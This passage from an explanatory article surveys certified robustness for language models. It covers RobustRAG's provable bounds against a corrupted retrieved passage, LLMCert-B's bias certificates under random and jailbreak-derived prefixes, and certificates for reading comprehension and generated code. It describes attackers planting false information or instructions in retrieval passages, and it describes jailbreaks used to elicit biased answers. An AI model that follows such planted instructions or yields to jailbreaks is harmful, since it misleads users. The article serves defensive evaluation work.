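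A second formula extends the guarantee to new prompts from the same task. It subtracts an allowance for sampling error, which is large because Zhou and colleagues held out only 30 prompts per task. Even if all 30 qualified, the formula could guarantee at most 68 percent accuracy.

The certificate covers only the first token of an answer. For free text, Zhou and colleagues corrected the activations in an intermediate layer, but they give no guarantee for the resulting answers. Correcting layer 8 recovered 69 percent of the loss on maths problems and 83 percent on TriviaQA, while correcting layer 32 made every result worse.

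### A guaranteed score for long answers

The clearest certificate for long text covers malicious passages added to the prompt, rather than rewording. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of documents and adds the best-matching passages to the prompt. An attacker who controls one of these passages can insert false information or instructions. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, which limits how much such a passage can affect the answer.

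An ordinary system gives the model all the retrieved passages together, so one bad passage can influence everything the model writes. RobustRAG runs the model separately on each passage or small group of passages, then combines the results in one of two ways. The main experiments used ten separate passages, and the attacker controlled one of them.

The keyword method collects the important words from each separate answer and counts how many answers contain each one. The model then writes a final answer using only the words that occur in enough answers. With the settings for long text, and if every passage yields an answer, a word must occur in at least four. The attacker can add at most one to any word's count, so words found in four or more clean answers are always kept, words found in fewer than three are always excluded, and the attacker can affect only the words found in exactly three.

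If there are five such words, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible keyword lists. The certifier generates the final answer for every list and scores each answer. The lowest score is a lower bound on the answer's score, whatever the attacker writes. If there are more than 15 such words, the certifier skips this step and reports a bound of zero.

The second method combines the separate runs one token at a time. For each passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and RobustRAG adds up each token's probabilities across the passages. If the highest total exceeds the second highest by more than a threshold η, RobustRAG uses the token with the highest total. Otherwise it uses the token that the model would choose without any passages.

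One corrupted passage can change the gap between two tokens by at most 1. Suppose η is 4 and the gap in the clean passages is A:

- If A is above 5, the leading token always wins.
- If A is above 3 but no more than 5, the attacker can choose between the leading token and the one chosen without passages.
- If A is above 0 but no more than 3, the program always uses the token chosen without passages.

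The attacker therefore cannot introduce a token of their own, except possibly when the top two tokens tie exactly. Wherever the attacker has a choice, the certifier follows both branches, producing a tree of all possible answers. As with the keyword method, the guarantee is the lowest score in the tree. The proof requires greedy decoding because random choices would add more branches.

Xiang and colleagues tested this on 50 biographies. GPT-4 wrote a reference biography from each person's Wikipedia page, and GPT-3.5 scored the generated biographies against that reference from 0 to 100. The table shows average scores.

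| Method | Mistral-7B, no attack | Mistral-7B, guaranteed | Llama-2-7B, no attack | Llama-2-7B, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 78.4 | None | 71.8 | None |
| Keywords | 64.8 | 46.6 | 62.2 | 46.4 |
| Token by token, η = 1 | 71.2 | 45.6 (estimate) | 70.6 | 38.8 (estimate) |
| Token by token, η = 4 | 63.4 | 51.2 | 62.4 | 41.6 |

The two estimates are not strict bounds. A low threshold often gives the attacker a choice, so the tree can contain more than 1,000 biographies. Scoring them all was impractical, so Xiang and colleagues used the lowest score in a random sample of 100, and that sample may miss the worst answer.

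The value of the guarantee depends on the model. Mistral-7B scored 59.4 without retrieval, which is higher than any of its guaranteed scores. Corrupted passages cannot affect a model that reads no passages, so someone who cared only about the worst case would do better to turn retrieval off for Mistral-7B. Llama-2-7B scored only 19.6 without retrieval, so its guaranteed score of 46.4 is an improvement.

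Generating biographies took 1.25 times as long with the token method as with ordinary retrieval, and 1.94 times as long with the keyword method. Certification takes more computation and requires clean passages and a reference answer. A user who receives a new answer has neither, so certification is a way to evaluate the system in advance.

RobustRAG proves a conformity property, and the score depends on GPT-3.5's judgement, so a biography with a wrong date of birth could still pass. The proof also does not cover reworded questions, because rewording would change the model's response to every passage at once and leave no unaffected majority.

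### Certificates for a distribution of prompts

Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, come closer to certifying output similarity for free text. Their framework, LLMCert-B, starts with prompts that differ only in a demographic term that should not affect the answer, such as "woman" or "man". It adds the same random prefix to each prompt, collects the model's answers and passes them together to a bias detector. The certificate bounds the probability that the detector finds no bias for a new prefix drawn from the same distribution.

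Each independent draw either passes or fails, so the framework can use the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact method for estimating a proportion. For example, if 45 of 50 draws pass, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true probability is 78 to 97 percent. Each draw uses two prompts, so 50 draws require 100 answers and 50 verdicts. Like ProTIP, the framework only needs to run the model.

Chaudhary and colleagues used three kinds of prefix: random tokens, mixtures of known jailbreaks (texts written to bypass a model's safety training), and jailbreaks with small random changes to their embeddings. The last kind works only with open models. Prefixes based on jailbreaks easily produced biased answers from leading models of the time, and larger models were not consistently fairer.

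The framework works with any distribution of prompts that a program can sample from, so it could test harmless rewordings as well as jailbreaks. A tester could draw random rewordings of a question and use a judge model to check whether the answers give the same advice. The result would be an average over rewordings and would again need a baseline from repeated runs of the same prompt.

Errors by the judge weaken the guarantee further. If the judge misses up to 10 percent of real differences, a proved pass rate of 78 percent guarantees only that about 76 percent of the pairs really agree. This calculation, the same one used for the missed typing errors in image prompts, requires a reliable estimate of the judge's error rate on answers of this kind.

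*Lumos* (2025), a later framework for specifying and certifying properties of language models, includes a similar test. The test requires answers to prompts with different demographic terms to have the same meaning, and a judge gives a yes-or-no verdict for each random prefix.

Other statistical certificates check correctness instead of similarity. *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2026) generates questions from knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities. It replaces names with synonyms and adds distracting text, then bounds the probability that a model answers a random question correctly. Tests in medicine and general knowledge revealed weaknesses that fixed test sets had missed. Because the graph supplies the correct answer, the tester does not have to compare two long texts.

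### Generated code

Tests can replace a judge when the output is code. ReCode, a 2022 benchmark, rewords the description of a programming task or makes changes such as renaming a function. Under its strictest measure, a model counts as solving a task only if its programs pass the tests for every variant tried.

If the model samples its output, this measure needs a baseline of repeated runs of the original prompt. Suppose a model writes a correct program 90 percent of the time, however the task is worded. Its programs will pass for all five variants of a prompt only 59 percent of the time, but the rate would be the same for five runs of the original prompt. The apparent loss of 31 points would come entirely from sampling.

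Passing the tests is a conformity property. A tester can certify it for random rewordings without a scoring model, using the same sampling guarantees as for typing errors in image prompts. The guarantee covers only what the tests check. If they check only whether users can log in, one wording might produce a program that encrypts passwords and another a program that stores them as plain text, and both would pass.
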